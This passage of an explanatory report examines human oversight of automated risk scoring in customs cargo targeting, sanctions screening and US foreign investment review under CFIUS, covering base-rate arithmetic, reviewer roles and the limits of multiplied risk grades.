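# Human Oversight of Automated Risk Scoring in Security and Regulatory Screening

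## What is automated risk scoring, and what does human oversight of it mean?

Automated risk scoring uses software to estimate, from data about a case, how much concern that case deserves. Border agencies apply it to travellers and cargo. Banks apply it to payments because the law requires them to look out for sanctioned customers. Officials who vet foreign investments for threats to national security, such as those at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), could use the same techniques. All of these are forms of screening, which means checking many cases to find the few that need closer examination or refusal. Human oversight is whatever part people keep in the process, which can range from an officer opening every file to a manager reading a quarterly report.

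Agencies have published very little about risk scoring in investment review. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on analogies with ports, asylum offices, criminal courts and staff vetting, which vary in quality.

### One case, from data to decision

*Supply Chain Security* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, gives an unusually full public account of a working screening chain. It examines how US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), chose which shipping containers to examine. CBP has revised the system since, but its basic structure is typical. About 13.4 million containers reached US seaports in fiscal year 2011, and CBP had far too few staff to examine them all.

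A shipment's carrier has to send CBP the manifest 24 hours before loading at the foreign port, and the importer adds ten more items, such as the country of origin. CBP's Automated Targeting System combines these with other records and applies a set of rules. One rule looks for a possible match between the trading parties and known terrorists, and another checks whether an address is missing. Each rule that finds something adds its own weight to a total called the risk score, which is meant to rank cases by how much concern they deserve. Thresholds divide the scores into low, medium and high. A medium or high score acts as a flag, which sends the case to closer review.

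CBP officers must then review the data on every medium-risk and high-risk shipment bound for their ports, and must hold a high-risk one for examination unless further research resolves the concern. They search the web, company records and visa files, and sometimes discover that a medium score came from a clerical error. Officers at all six targeting units the auditors visited described the score as a starting point. An override is a decision that departs from what the score implies. CBP's policy allowed officers to override a low score by selecting the shipment for examination, and to override a high score by waiving the examination if they had articulable reasons.

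The next stage is the decision to release the container, examine it or, before it sails, forbid the carrier to load it. In screening generally, an adverse decision is a refusal, block, condition or long delay that affects the person or firm under review. Many screening systems end with an appeal stage, in which that person or firm asks someone else to review the decision, but GAO does not describe one for cargo.

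Appeals, where they exist, correct only false positives, which are harmless cases that the system flags. Nobody complains about a false negative, a case of real concern that the system does not flag, because the only party who knows about it is happy with the result. An agency finds these errors only if it checks cases it was inclined to pass, as CBP did to some extent. All six units examined some containers regardless of score, such as every seventh one off a vessel, and a separate programme picked shipments at random to test compliance with trade and security law. Without such checks an agency has little idea what its score misses, though they can look like wasted effort.

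CBP's own figures suggest that the score missed many potential threats. Among shipments in which examiners found a potential threat between summer 2011 and spring 2012, the rules had rated 6.3% as high risk and 93.7% as medium or low. Among the harmless shipments that CBP examined, 3.6% had scored high. These numbers are rough, partly because they cover only examined shipments. CBP had also never found a true terrorist threat in a container, so it counted finds that it believed resembled one. The auditors' larger complaint was that CBP had not been monitoring the figures. It had chosen that version of the rules by estimating how much work it would create at the ports, without testing whether it found threats better than the previous version, and then did not measure its performance for 18 months. According to GAO, CBP adopted a procedure in May 2015 that requires such a comparison, and also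 requires a review of the rules whenever they miss a performance target for two consecutive quarters.

### What sits behind the number

The word "score" covers several kinds of machinery, and they go wrong in different ways.

The simplest kind of risk scoring uses fixed rules, which are conditions that somebody wrote down. CBP's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for the targeting system gives the example of a commodity that rarely comes from a given country, and traces the rules to officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. Anyone with access can read and challenge such a rule, but it covers only what its author thought of.

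Watchlist matching compares a name with a list of names. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, runs a public search page that does this. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* explains that one algorithm compares how two names sound and another compares their characters, and together they produce a similarity score of up to 100, which marks an exact match. According to OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021), the page uses approximate matching only for the name field. The score therefore measures only how similar two names are, and an innocent person who shares a listed name can score 100 without posing any danger. Users choose the score below which the page hides results. OFAC (2014) declined to recommend a threshold, saying that users "must make their own match threshold determinations" based on their own assessment of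 risk.

CBP's cargo rules form a weighted checklist, which adds up points for separate warning signs. Many of the tools that American courts use before trial work the same way, counting prior convictions, pending charges and missed court dates. In a trained statistical model, a fitting procedure uses past cases to determine how much each sign should count. This requires many past cases with known outcomes. There may be hardly any for the gravest threats, and CBP had none because it had no true threat on record. Agencies do list models among their tools. DHS's 2025 inventory of 238 AI uses includes a "Passport Anomaly Model", according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), though outsiders can learn almost nothing about a tool's method from its name.

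A language model that summarises a file may influence the decision without producing a score. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that condenses asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. According to the written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), specialists read every summary before release during the pilot and withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the rest. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the campaigning Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, report that the Home Office is now using the tool and argue that this could be unlawful. The minister says in *Asylum* that officials cannot use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves. A bad summary then only wastes some of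 their time, but if they are too busy to read the evidence, they will decide the claim without whatever the summary left out, and there will be no score to show that software influenced the decision.

American immigration officers have a comparable tool, which FedScoop describes as using generative AI to extract information from rap sheets and warrants. An investment file can run to hundreds of pages of ownership charts and contracts, so investment reviewers may well turn to an automated summary sooner than to a score.

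### Three jobs for a person

The minister answered that the Home Office had designed the asylum tool around the "Human in the Loop" principle. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that writers use this phrase to imply safety without specifying what the human does or what that achieves, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound clean. The criticism seems fair, and the remedy is to state what the human's job is.

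A person may decide each case using a score or summary from the software, or may supervise a system that decides. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines the supervisory role as one in which the process generates a decision by default and the human is able to prevent, modify or override it. In practice, the two roles differ in what happens when the person is away. Cases pile up if the person was deciding them, but go through anyway if the person was supervising. The paper defends the supervisor who watches and deliberately lets an output stand, on the grounds that the supervisor would have stopped a defective one. That defence depends on whether the supervisor really would have done so.

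The remaining job is to govern the system as a whole, which means setting its objectives, choosing its data and thresholds, studying its results in bulk, and withdrawing it if they are bad. GAO criticized CBP over this job, although the officers at the ports were doing theirs.

The literature usually calls these positions in, on and over the loop. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe how each typically fails. People who approve every case start to rubber-stamp when the volume rises. Supervisors lose vigilance and tire of alerts. Governors see aggregate figures, so they notice harm to an individual late. They advise combining the roles according to the stakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as layers, each with its own monitoring, deciding and intervening. One person can work in two layers at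 once, like a radiologist who overrides a wrong reading and also reports the pattern to whoever runs the system.

Writers disagree about which role suits which risk. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves supervision for low-risk systems, whereas Darapaneni and colleagues would use it for fraud alerts, where a mistake can freeze somebody's account. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that, regardless of role, oversight should become more formal and robust as the risk to people grows, and that its effect depends on how an organisation designs it and carries it out. This approach is probably sounder, because none of the three roles guarantees meaningful human review. Such review requires a person with the authority, information, time and competence to reach a different result from the software's. Even an official with the power to decide every case may show automation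 bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

### Cases that nobody opens

Agencies that use risk scores tend to insist that the software does not make decisions. In 2010, DHS responded in the Federal Register to a member of the public who objected that algorithms cannot make accurate security judgements. It said that its targeting system "does not, by itself, form administrative decisions" and only supports the officers who do. This description is reasonable for flagged cases but fits unflagged ones poorly.

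A risk score sorts cases by how much attention each will get before any official makes a decision. In air cargo, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*, GAO estimated that CBP's system selects fewer than 0.5% of shipments for manual review. CBP attributes the low rate of intervention to the shippers, which are mostly known, high-volume firms, and that may be a good reason not to review their shipments. Still, the data and the threshold determined the outcome for each shipment that wasn't selected, without an official considering it and choosing to let it pass.

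So a single system can give people two different jobs. Officers decide each case that scores above the threshold, while the software decides the rest, which the people who govern the system control only by choosing the threshold and sampling the cases below it. An agency can also have officers review low-scoring cases. At the seaports in GAO's audit, officers at five of the six units ran extra searches to make sure that somebody had reviewed every shipment. This took labour, and the officers were reviewing data on a screen; CBP scanned only 4.13% of containers in fiscal 2011.

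Official categories do not handle unopened cases well. Just Security reported that DHS had classed some AI uses as having no impact on rights because a human reviews the output. Under the current federal test, as quoted by Nextgov, a use is "high impact" if its output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety. A case that nobody opens may involve no recorded decision, even though the score was the only reason it wasn't opened. This matters more in security screening than it might in credit, for example, because the harm from a wrongly ignored case falls on the public and can be very large.

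### The arithmetic of rare cases

The meaning of a high score depends most on the base rate, the share of screened cases that are of real concern. Suppose a government screens 5,000 investment deals, 10 of which are of real concern, using a score with two possible thresholds. The looser threshold catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, while the stricter one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

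| Invented example: 5,000 deals, 10 of real concern | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless deals flagged | about 100 | about 25 |
| All flags | about 109 | about 32 |
| Real cases missed | 1 | 3 |
| Share of flags that are real | about 8% | about 22% |

When 10 of 5,000 deals are real problems, a score that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag about 9 problem deals and 100 harmless ones. About eleven of every twelve flagged deals are therefore harmless, and even at the stricter threshold a flagged deal is probably fine. A flag still raises the chance that a deal is a real problem from 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 12, which is ample reason to look more closely but a very poor reason to refuse the deal.

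Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out the general relationship for tools that American courts use to predict violent re-offending. The key quantity is the likelihood ratio, the rate at which a tool flags real cases divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Bayes' theorem then gives

odds that a flagged case is real = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

In the invented example, the odds before the flag are 10 to 4,990. The looser threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 9 to 100 that a flag is correct, as in the table. The ratio would have to be 499 for half of the flags to be correct. Pollanen estimates that existing pretrial tools have ratios between 2 and 6. CBP's cargo figures are limited evidence, but they imply a ratio below 2 for the high-risk band. The invented score therefore performs much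 better than real tools seem to. With a ratio of 4 and the same 10 real cases in 5,000, about one flag in 126 would be correct.

Rescaling a score so that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies does not help, because, as Pollanen proves, it leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut-off unchanged as long as the cases stay in the same order. The figure that developers most often publish, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well a tool ranks risky cases above safe ones, but it takes no account of how rare the risky ones are. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 is right in about 70% of its flags when half of all cases are risky, and in about 10% when 3% are. An agency that buys a score because it was accurate elsewhere therefore knows little about how often its own flags will be right.

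Unequal scrutiny makes the problem worse for some groups. In a stylised calculation, Pollanen assumes that two groups have the same 3% rate of violence, but that harmless members of one group pick up recorded "risk factors" more often because police watch them more. Flags are then correct 64% of the time in the less-watched group and 11% of the time in the more-watched group. The calculation concerns defendants and makes strong simplifying assumptions, but something similar could plausibly happen to investors from countries that intelligence services follow closely. Their files would be thicker for reasons unrelated to the deal under review.

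People are bad at this kind of reasoning, even people whose jobs require it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cites the standard example from medicine. If 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, then only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Physicians often give a much higher figure because they confuse the test's detection rate with the chance that a positive result is right. A reviewer who hears that a score "catches 90%" can easily make the same mistake.

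The closest precedent in national security is the lie detector. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 staff of security organisations, 10 of them spies, who take a test more accurate than any polygraph in the field. Depending on the threshold, between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent. If 10,000 criminal suspects took the same test and half were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. A polygraph is unlike a deal score, but the council states that the result holds for any procedure of similar accuracy. The base rate made more difference than either the accuracy or the threshold. In real screening, people can only put rough bounds on the base rate, and the figure of 10 in 5,000 is therefore a rough assumption.

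If a test's accuracy is fixed, moving the threshold can reduce false accusations only by missing more offenders, and vice versa. The National Research Council called a threshold "suspicious" if it catches most offenders but accuses many loyal staff, and "friendly" if it accuses few of them but misses most offenders. It found both unacceptable for screening staff at the US nuclear laboratories. A friendly test might still deter people who don't know how lenient it is, but the council warned that officials who put too much faith in a passed test might relax their other precautions.

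In the invented example, moving from the looser threshold to the stricter one saves about 77 reviews and lets two more dangerous deals through. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how much harm a missed deal would do and on what happens after a flag. If a flag only means that an analyst spends an afternoon on the file, 77 extra reviews are a small burden, but they may not be if each one delays a foreign buyer by months. The council thought that elected officials or their designees should make these trade-offs, since they involve weighing harms to different people. In practice, the people who estimate the workload can end up making the choice, as happened when CBP chose its cargo rules in 2011, and the staffing budget then determines how many missed threats the country accepts.

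Whoever sets the threshold also determines the reviewer's task. At the looser setting, the reviewer has to find 9 real cases among 109 flagged deals. A reviewer who cleared all 109 would be correct on 100 of them but would let through all 9 real cases that the score had caught.

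## How does foreign investment review work, and where can a score enter it?

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose members are seven government departments and two White House offices. The committee reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses, certain smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some purchases of land near places such as military bases. It may consider only a deal's effect on national security. Most investors don't have to file, but many do because a deal that CFIUS clears gets a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not normally reopen it. An unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely, according to *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

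### From filing to decision

Investors can file a declaration or a notice. A declaration is a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal, start a review itself, ask for a notice, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the short form. A notice is much more detailed and starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation, which can last another 45 days. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or control by a foreign government go to investigation unless CFIUS determines that they will not impair national security.

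When CFIUS finds a risk that other laws do not address, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement that sets binding conditions for the investment to proceed. An agreement might keep foreign visitors out of a laboratory or require a government-approved security officer at the company. At the end of 2025, agencies were monitoring compliance with 234 sets of conditions. If no conditions would be adequate and the parties do not abandon the deal, CFIUS can refer it to the President. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the President can block a deal only after finding both that credible evidence suggests the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and that other laws do not give adequate authority to protect it.

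CFIUS, in its annual report to Congress for 2025, gives the following figures.

| Stage | Legal time limit | Filings from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | 140 assessed: 92 cleared, 36 asked to file a notice |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | 207 |
| Investigation | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 114 of the 207 |
| Clearance with a mitigation agreement | Within the limits above | 15 |
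| Decision by the President | 15 days | 2, both prohibitions |

That makes 347 filings, up from 325 in 2024 but below the 2022 peak of 440, according to a memorandum by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). Parties withdrew 61 of the notices and refiled 51 of those, 37 of them before the end of the year, so CFIUS saw at most about 310 separate deals. Refiling restarts the review period, and parties mostly do it when CFIUS has told them about a risk and they want more time to consider its conditions. CSIS reports that some practitioners tell companies to allow five or six months.

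Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that CFIUS has begun using an internal "shot clock" that escalates cases to speed up decisions. CFIUS does not appear to have published any rules for it, and investors cannot enforce it. According to Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026), senior officials in certain agencies also seem more willing to challenge staff recommendations late in a case. An official who first sees a complicated file late in the review and under time pressure is probably the most likely to rely on a grade or summary, if the file contains one.

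### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

CFIUS cannot impose conditions on a deal, or send it to the President, because it has a bad feeling about the buyer. The law requires a risk-based analysis that includes credible evidence and assesses three elements. CFIUS sets out the definitions on its risk framework page:

- Threat is a function of a foreign person's intent and capability to take action that would impair national security.
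- Vulnerabilities are the extent to which the nature of the American business makes national security susceptible to impairment.
- Consequences are the potential effects on national security that could reasonably result if the threat actor exploited those vulnerabilities.

Suppose a company with a record of passing designs to its country's army wants to buy the only American maker of a radar part. The record is evidence of threat. The vulnerability is that the maker holds sensitive designs and has no competitors. The consequence might be that a foreign army learns how the radar works or that the Pentagon can no longer buy the part.

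On July 29, 2026, the Treasury launched a new CFIUS website that includes a "risk matrix". The matrix is a table of descriptions, whereas in risk management the term usually means a grid that grades likelihood against severity. The eight rows of the CFIUS table cover critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, sensitive operational or technical information, personal data, the integrity of products, proximity to government sites, continuity of supply and the transfer of technology. For each, the table describes what a threat, a vulnerability and a consequence would look like. In the row on proximity, for instance, the vulnerability is that the business or property is near a government installation, but the table doesn't specify how near.

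The matrix contains no numbers, weights or grades, and no rule for combining its columns. CFIUS warns readers not to take it as "a final position, policy, commitment, or recommendation", and reserves the right to demand quite different conditions or to recommend a prohibition. A developer could easily turn the matrix into a scoring form, but would have to invent every weight.

### The deals that nobody filed

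A non-notified transaction is a deal within CFIUS's jurisdiction that the parties did not file, so CFIUS has to find it. A Treasury office does this work. CFIUS lists its sources as tips from the public, referrals from Congress and other agencies, media reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of potential cases, investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two other cases the parties filed after the Treasury contacted them, without a formal request.

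CFIUS does nearly all of its sorting when it narrows thousands of candidates to 90. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, it dropped more than 95% of them, and it does not explain how it chose. It also does not describe any random check on the deals it dropped, like the one that CBP's compliance programme ran on cargo. It may well have good reasons, since many deals will be too small, of too little interest or outside its jurisdiction. But this stage is triage, which means deciding how much attention a case gets before anyone decides the case itself, and outsiders can see less of it than of any other part of the process.

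This stage is also the most likely place for automation. There are far more candidate deals than analysts can properly read about, and much of the information is already in databases, with fields for the buyer's country and the target's industry. A wrong flag does little damage, because it only leads an analyst to spend time on a deal or, at worst, to write to the parties with questions. CFIUS can look into a deal on suspicion alone, without the risk-based analysis it needs to impose conditions.

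CFIUS already runs a filter of this kind for a different purpose. Congress requires a yearly study of investment from countries that boycott Israel or do not ban terrorist organisations, and CFIUS builds it partly from PitchBook, a commercial database of deals. The study selects deals by country and leaves out any that the database records as giving the buyer less than half of the company. For 2025 it identified 13 deals, and staff could find no public price for 10. A filter for finding risky deals would have to do much better, because CFIUS also has jurisdiction over some small stakes, and databases are likely to be least complete on unadvertised private deals.

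A score could also plausibly enter at intake, where staff check that each filing is complete, send it to the right agencies and decide whether a short declaration is enough. CFIUS took an average of 30.1 days to answer a declaration in 2025, with a median of 30.0, which suggests that easy cases waited as long as hard ones. It cleared 67% of all filings in the first assessment or review period. Software that identified the easy cases on the first day could therefore save a lot of waiting, but its mistakes would be worse than mistakes in the search for unfiled deals. A dangerous deal cleared after a quick reading gets a safe harbor, whereas CFIUS can still review an unfiled deal that it missed.

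A score is less promising in the later stages because it would save little work. There were 114 investigations in 2025, few enough for people to read, and the disputed points often rest on classified evidence or on negotiations with the parties. An automated summary of the file might save more work.

### Sorting investors by ownership

The clearest example of rule-based sorting in American investment review is CFIUS's Known Investor Program, in which frequent investors submit detailed information before they have a deal to file. The Treasury created it in response to President Trump's February 2025 call for a "fast track" for investors from allied and partner countries. Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported in September that the program was still a pilot and would probably go live in early 2027.

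The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) contains draft eligibility rules. Each is a yes-or-no question, and one wrong answer excludes the investor. The investor must have filed at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to file another within 12 months. Its headquarters cannot be in an "adversary country", a category that the President defines and that includes China. The other main tests concern ownership and control:

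- No adversary government, and nobody on certain American sanctions, export-control and military lists, may hold more than 10% of the investor, directly or indirectly, or have the right to appoint a director.
- No outside company based in an adversary country, and no national of one, may hold more than 25%.
- No director or officer may be a national of an adversary country or principally located in one.
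- No more than half of the investor's employees may work in adversary countries.

Investors apply these rules to themselves and certify the answers. The rules sort investors much as a score threshold would, although no score is involved.

An investor that passes gets less than the phrase "fast track" implies. The Treasury Department states that taking part does not guarantee any outcome, and CFIUS adds that the program will not change its jurisdiction or the process in the statute. CSIS observes that the program can speed up only the assessment of threat, because vulnerability depends on what the investor wants to buy. For example, CFIUS may know a Canadian pension fund well and still have new questions when the fund bids for a company that maintains missile sites. This limits the harm that a badly set threshold can do, provided that reviewers examine each new deal as carefully as they would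 if the buyer were not on the list.

Investors can also arrange their ownership to stay under a cut-off. Under the draft rule, an investor must state whether any one outside company or person from an adversary country holds more than 25% of it. An investor could pass even if four unconnected companies of this kind each held 20%, or 80% in total. An attentive official would notice, because the questionnaire that follows requires investors to list every holder of more than 5%. The program therefore depends on someone reading the questionnaire as well as checking the eligibility answers. The Treasury was also still asking the public how often investors should have to update their information, which matters because a fund can change owners after it joins.

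Swift and Soh of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that generally favours tighter controls, raise a more basic objection in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (2026). They argue that the real problem is hidden ownership rather than slow approvals. A foreign adversary can set up an American company in minutes without disclosing who owns it, then use it to buy things without appearing foreign. Americans form more than two million companies and similar entities a year, far too many for CFIUS to track. Swift and Soh cite Canyon Bridge, a California fund that bid for an American chipmaker in 2016 with Chinese state money. They want the government to enforce an ownership disclosure law that it has largely waived, and to exclude investors from more countries.

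They are right that a percentage threshold measures only disclosed ownership. But the objection applies less to the program itself, because a new shell company with no history of filings could not join, and the people who hide behind such companies would not apply anyway. The important question is whether CFIUS uses the time it saves on known investors to look for unknown ones, which the program's rules do not require.

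The European Union's Regulation 2026/1386, which applies from January 2028, has a comparable design. It provides filtering criteria to narrow down the investments needing attention and common risk factors for judging them. The European Commission's 2024 proposal for the law illustrates such a filter. Among other triggers, a national authority would have had to notify the other governments of an investment in a listed sensitive field if a foreign state controlled the investor, the investor was under EU sanctions, or a member state had refused or attached conditions to one of the investor's earlier investments. Unlike the American rules, which identify investors who can safely receive a quicker review, the proposed filter identifies deals that deserve a closer one, and it considers the target as well as the buyer. It has the same weakness on hidden ownership, since a state that conceals its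 control does not trigger it.

Risk factors give officials more discretion than fixed criteria do. The 2019 regulation that the new one replaces already let governments consider whether a foreign state controlled the investor, including through "significant funding", but it set no weight or cut-off for that factor. Officials can apply such a factor to arrangements that no rule anticipated, but they can also apply it inconsistently, which is why fixed criteria are attractive.

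### What the government has disclosed about its tools

CFIUS and the Treasury have published nothing that shows a score determining the outcome of an investment case, and it is easy to read too much into most of what they have published about software.

The most direct statement is in CFIUS's annual report, which lists "evaluating new tools and datasets" among its efforts to find unfiled deals. This doesn't establish that CFIUS uses any of these tools, which could as easily be better databases as models. The Treasury also set up an Office of Research and Analysis in 2025 to give CFIUS its own scientists, engineers and data specialists. CFIUS's *OIS Leadership Structure* lists "investment security data analysis" as part of the office's work but doesn't explain what the analysis involves.

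The same office runs the Investment Security Technology Initiative. CFIUS's page on the initiative describes briefings and conferences at which outside experts help officials understand new technologies, and doesn't mention triage or scoring. In a draft of the page on a Treasury development server, CFIUS would use the initiative to "improve case intake and triage workflows" and to see "risk indicators" across cases. None of this wording is on the live page. The draft may be placeholder text or an abandoned plan, so it at most suggests that officials have thought about automating intake.

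Department-wide documents add little evidence about whether CFIUS uses AI. *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025) lists the department's most important uses of AI, such as spotting money laundering and sanctions evasion, and does not mention foreign investment. The Treasury also published an inventory of its AI uses in January 2026. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* counts sixty uses at the tax agency, nearly half of the total according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The inventory leaves out classified uses, so CFIUS could have a tool even if the inventory lists none. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) reports that the department's intelligence office had no AI capabilities in April 2025, but that office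 is separate from the CFIUS staff, and the finding is more than a year and a half old.

Other agencies that take part in reviews may have their own tools. BriefGlance's *U.S. Air Force Adopts Accrete's AI Platform to Mitigate FOCI Risks*, a summary of a vendor's news, reports that the Air Force has selected a system called Argus to look for risks from foreign ownership. This is weak evidence about what Argus does and doesn't show that it affects CFIUS cases, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone involved still works by hand. CSIS reports that some of the investors and groups that commented on the Known Investor Program urged CFIUS to pilot AI screening. In its own briefing, CSIS sees potential in software that scans public and commercial records for links between companies and investors.

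### Multiplying the three elements

An agency could turn the legal definitions into a score by grading the threat, vulnerability and consequence of each deal and multiplying the grades, then sort the deals by score. CFIUS has not said that it does this, but American agencies have used the formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised it in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). Cox wrote about attacks on buildings and utilities, but most of his objections also apply to investment, because both involve intelligent opponents and very few past cases.

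Multiplying the grades has an advantage over adding them. A deal is dangerous only if all three elements are present, and a product falls to near zero when any one grade does. If a close ally wants to buy a vital port, adding the grades would produce a worrying total, while multiplying them would not.

The trouble begins when the elements depend on each other. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a buyer is a front for a foreign army. If it is, it will misuse the company with a probability of 0.9 and do 100 units of harm. If it isn't, the probability is 0.05 and the harm is 10 units. To keep things simple, assume that any attempt would succeed, so that vulnerability equals 1. The average threat is then 0.22 and the average consequence is 28, and multiplying them gives about 6.2. The harm that officials should actually expect is

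0.2 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 10 = 18.4,

which is three times as much. Averaging each element separately loses the fact that the buyer who could do the most harm is also the one most likely to try. Cox's general complaint is that the formula takes no account of such correlations. CFIUS's definitions practically guarantee them, since they define consequence as what could result if this particular threat actor exploited these particular vulnerabilities.

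Cox also objected to treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability. Neglecting a town's flood defences doesn't make a flood more likely, but a hostile buyer looks for companies that are valuable and lightly watched, so the threat depends on the vulnerability. It can also depend on the score. If nobody opens low-scoring files, an adversary who learns how to get a low score will arrange the purchase to get one, and the system will be least reliable for the people it is most important to catch. Cox preferred models that calculate how an opponent would respond to each possible defence. These are much harder to build and require assumptions about what the opponent wants.

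If officials rate each element as low, medium or high, the ratings show only an order. To multiply them, someone must first assign them numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine which deal looks worse.

| Invented example: numbers assigned to the grades | Deal A: medium on all three | Deal B: high threat, high vulnerability, low consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3 | 8 | 9 |
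| Low = 1, medium = 3, high = 4 | 27 | 16 |

Deal B is riskier in the first row and Deal A is riskier in the second, although no official has changed a rating. In another paper from the same year, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox showed that grids built from ordered grades can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Scores for separate deals also do not add up to the deals' combined risk, which is one of the limitations Cox identified in the formula. CFIUS considers whether a buyer has made several investments in one sector or supply chain. Five small purchases might each deserve a low score and together give the buyer control of a component that the armed forces need. A system that scores one deal at a time would miss this unless someone had set it up to include the buyer's other holdings.

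These objections are most serious when an agency decides something on the number alone. Even a crude product might be better than order of arrival for choosing which of several thousand unfiled deals to read about first. The agency would have to test this, which requires knowing which deals turned out to be harmful.

### Few outcomes to learn from

CBP can check what is in a container by opening it, but CFIUS has no equivalent check. When the President blocks a purchase, nobody learns whether the buyer would have stolen the technology. If CFIUS imposes conditions and nothing bad happens, the conditions may have worked, or the buyer may have been harmless. Even when a deal that CFIUS cleared years ago looks like a success, designs may have been leaking unnoticed.

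Researchers who study prediction call a milder form of this the selective labels problem. A bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. But it does see what happened to many thousands of loans, while CFIUS often can't be sure of the outcome even for the deals it allowed.

Deals that closed without review come closest to a fair test, because the government did nothing to prevent any harm. Swift and Soh describe the personal information that a Chinese group could access after buying an insurer of American intelligence officials in 2015, before CFIUS had reviewed the purchase. Access does not prove misuse, so a developer who labelled this deal "harmful" in a training set would be recording a judgement about the danger rather than an observed result.

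A developer would probably fall back on training a model on CFIUS's past decisions to predict what the committee is likely to do. These predictions could help with planning the workload. But if CFIUS had always overlooked some type of danger, the model would give deals with that danger a low score, which would give reviewers another reason to overlook it.

A scoring model would have few decisions to train on. Among the notices filed in 2025, CFIUS cleared 15 with mitigation agreements, parties abandoned seven deals because they could not satisfy its security concerns, and the President prohibited two. These roughly two dozen cases of serious concern were spread over industries from software to semiconductors. CFIUS does not publish outcomes by the buyer's country, so outsiders could not check whether a model trained on so few examples had learned much beyond the buyer's nationality.

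The standards behind those decisions also keep changing. Paul, Weiss notes that CFIUS required mitigation in about 21% of distinct deals in 2023 and for about 12% of notices in 2025. The bases differ, so the comparison is rough, but the fall is consistent with the President's instruction to stop using open-ended agreements. CFIUS cleared 78% of declarations in 2024 and 66% in 2025, which could be due to riskier deals, government shutdowns or a stricter committee. Fitting a model to those years would not reveal which. According to Covington, the agencies are still debating whether any foreign company should be able to buy the only supplier for a key defence programme. Training a model on earlier cases would in effect build one answer into its scores without anyone having chosen it.

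Secrecy keeps most people from trying to build a risk score for foreign investment review. With limited exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep what parties submit confidential, including the fact that they filed. A private vendor therefore has to build its product from other material, such as sanctions lists, company registers and news about famous cases. These sources give much better information about buyers the government already knows than about those it is trying to find.

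Developers can build a tool from fixed rules or a general-purpose language model without a set of labelled deals, but no one can measure how often its ratings of danger are right without one. Narrower tools are easier to check. If software traces the ultimate owner of a fund, an analyst can compare the answer with company records and with what the fund certified to CFIUS, and can count the errors without knowing whether the fund would ever have done harm.

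## What contextual and diplomatic judgement does a score leave out?

Even when software correctly traces every owner of a fund, a government must still decide what to do about a purchase by that fund. Defenders of human review often say that a machine lacks context. This can mean that it lacks facts, interpretation or authority, and each of these needs a different remedy.

### Facts, interpretation and authority

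A score's data may not include a buyer's intentions, a fund manager's friendship with a general, or an intercepted message that only a few officials may read. Even when the data include a fact, the score may not reflect its significance. A database will list a Gulf state's stake in a company as 12% whether Washington currently regards that state as a partner or as a worry. A score also has no authority to act for a government. Someone with that authority must assure an allied prime minister that a refusal is not an insult, or trade a concession for a condition. They must also accept that the buyer's country may punish an exporter who had nothing to do with the deal.

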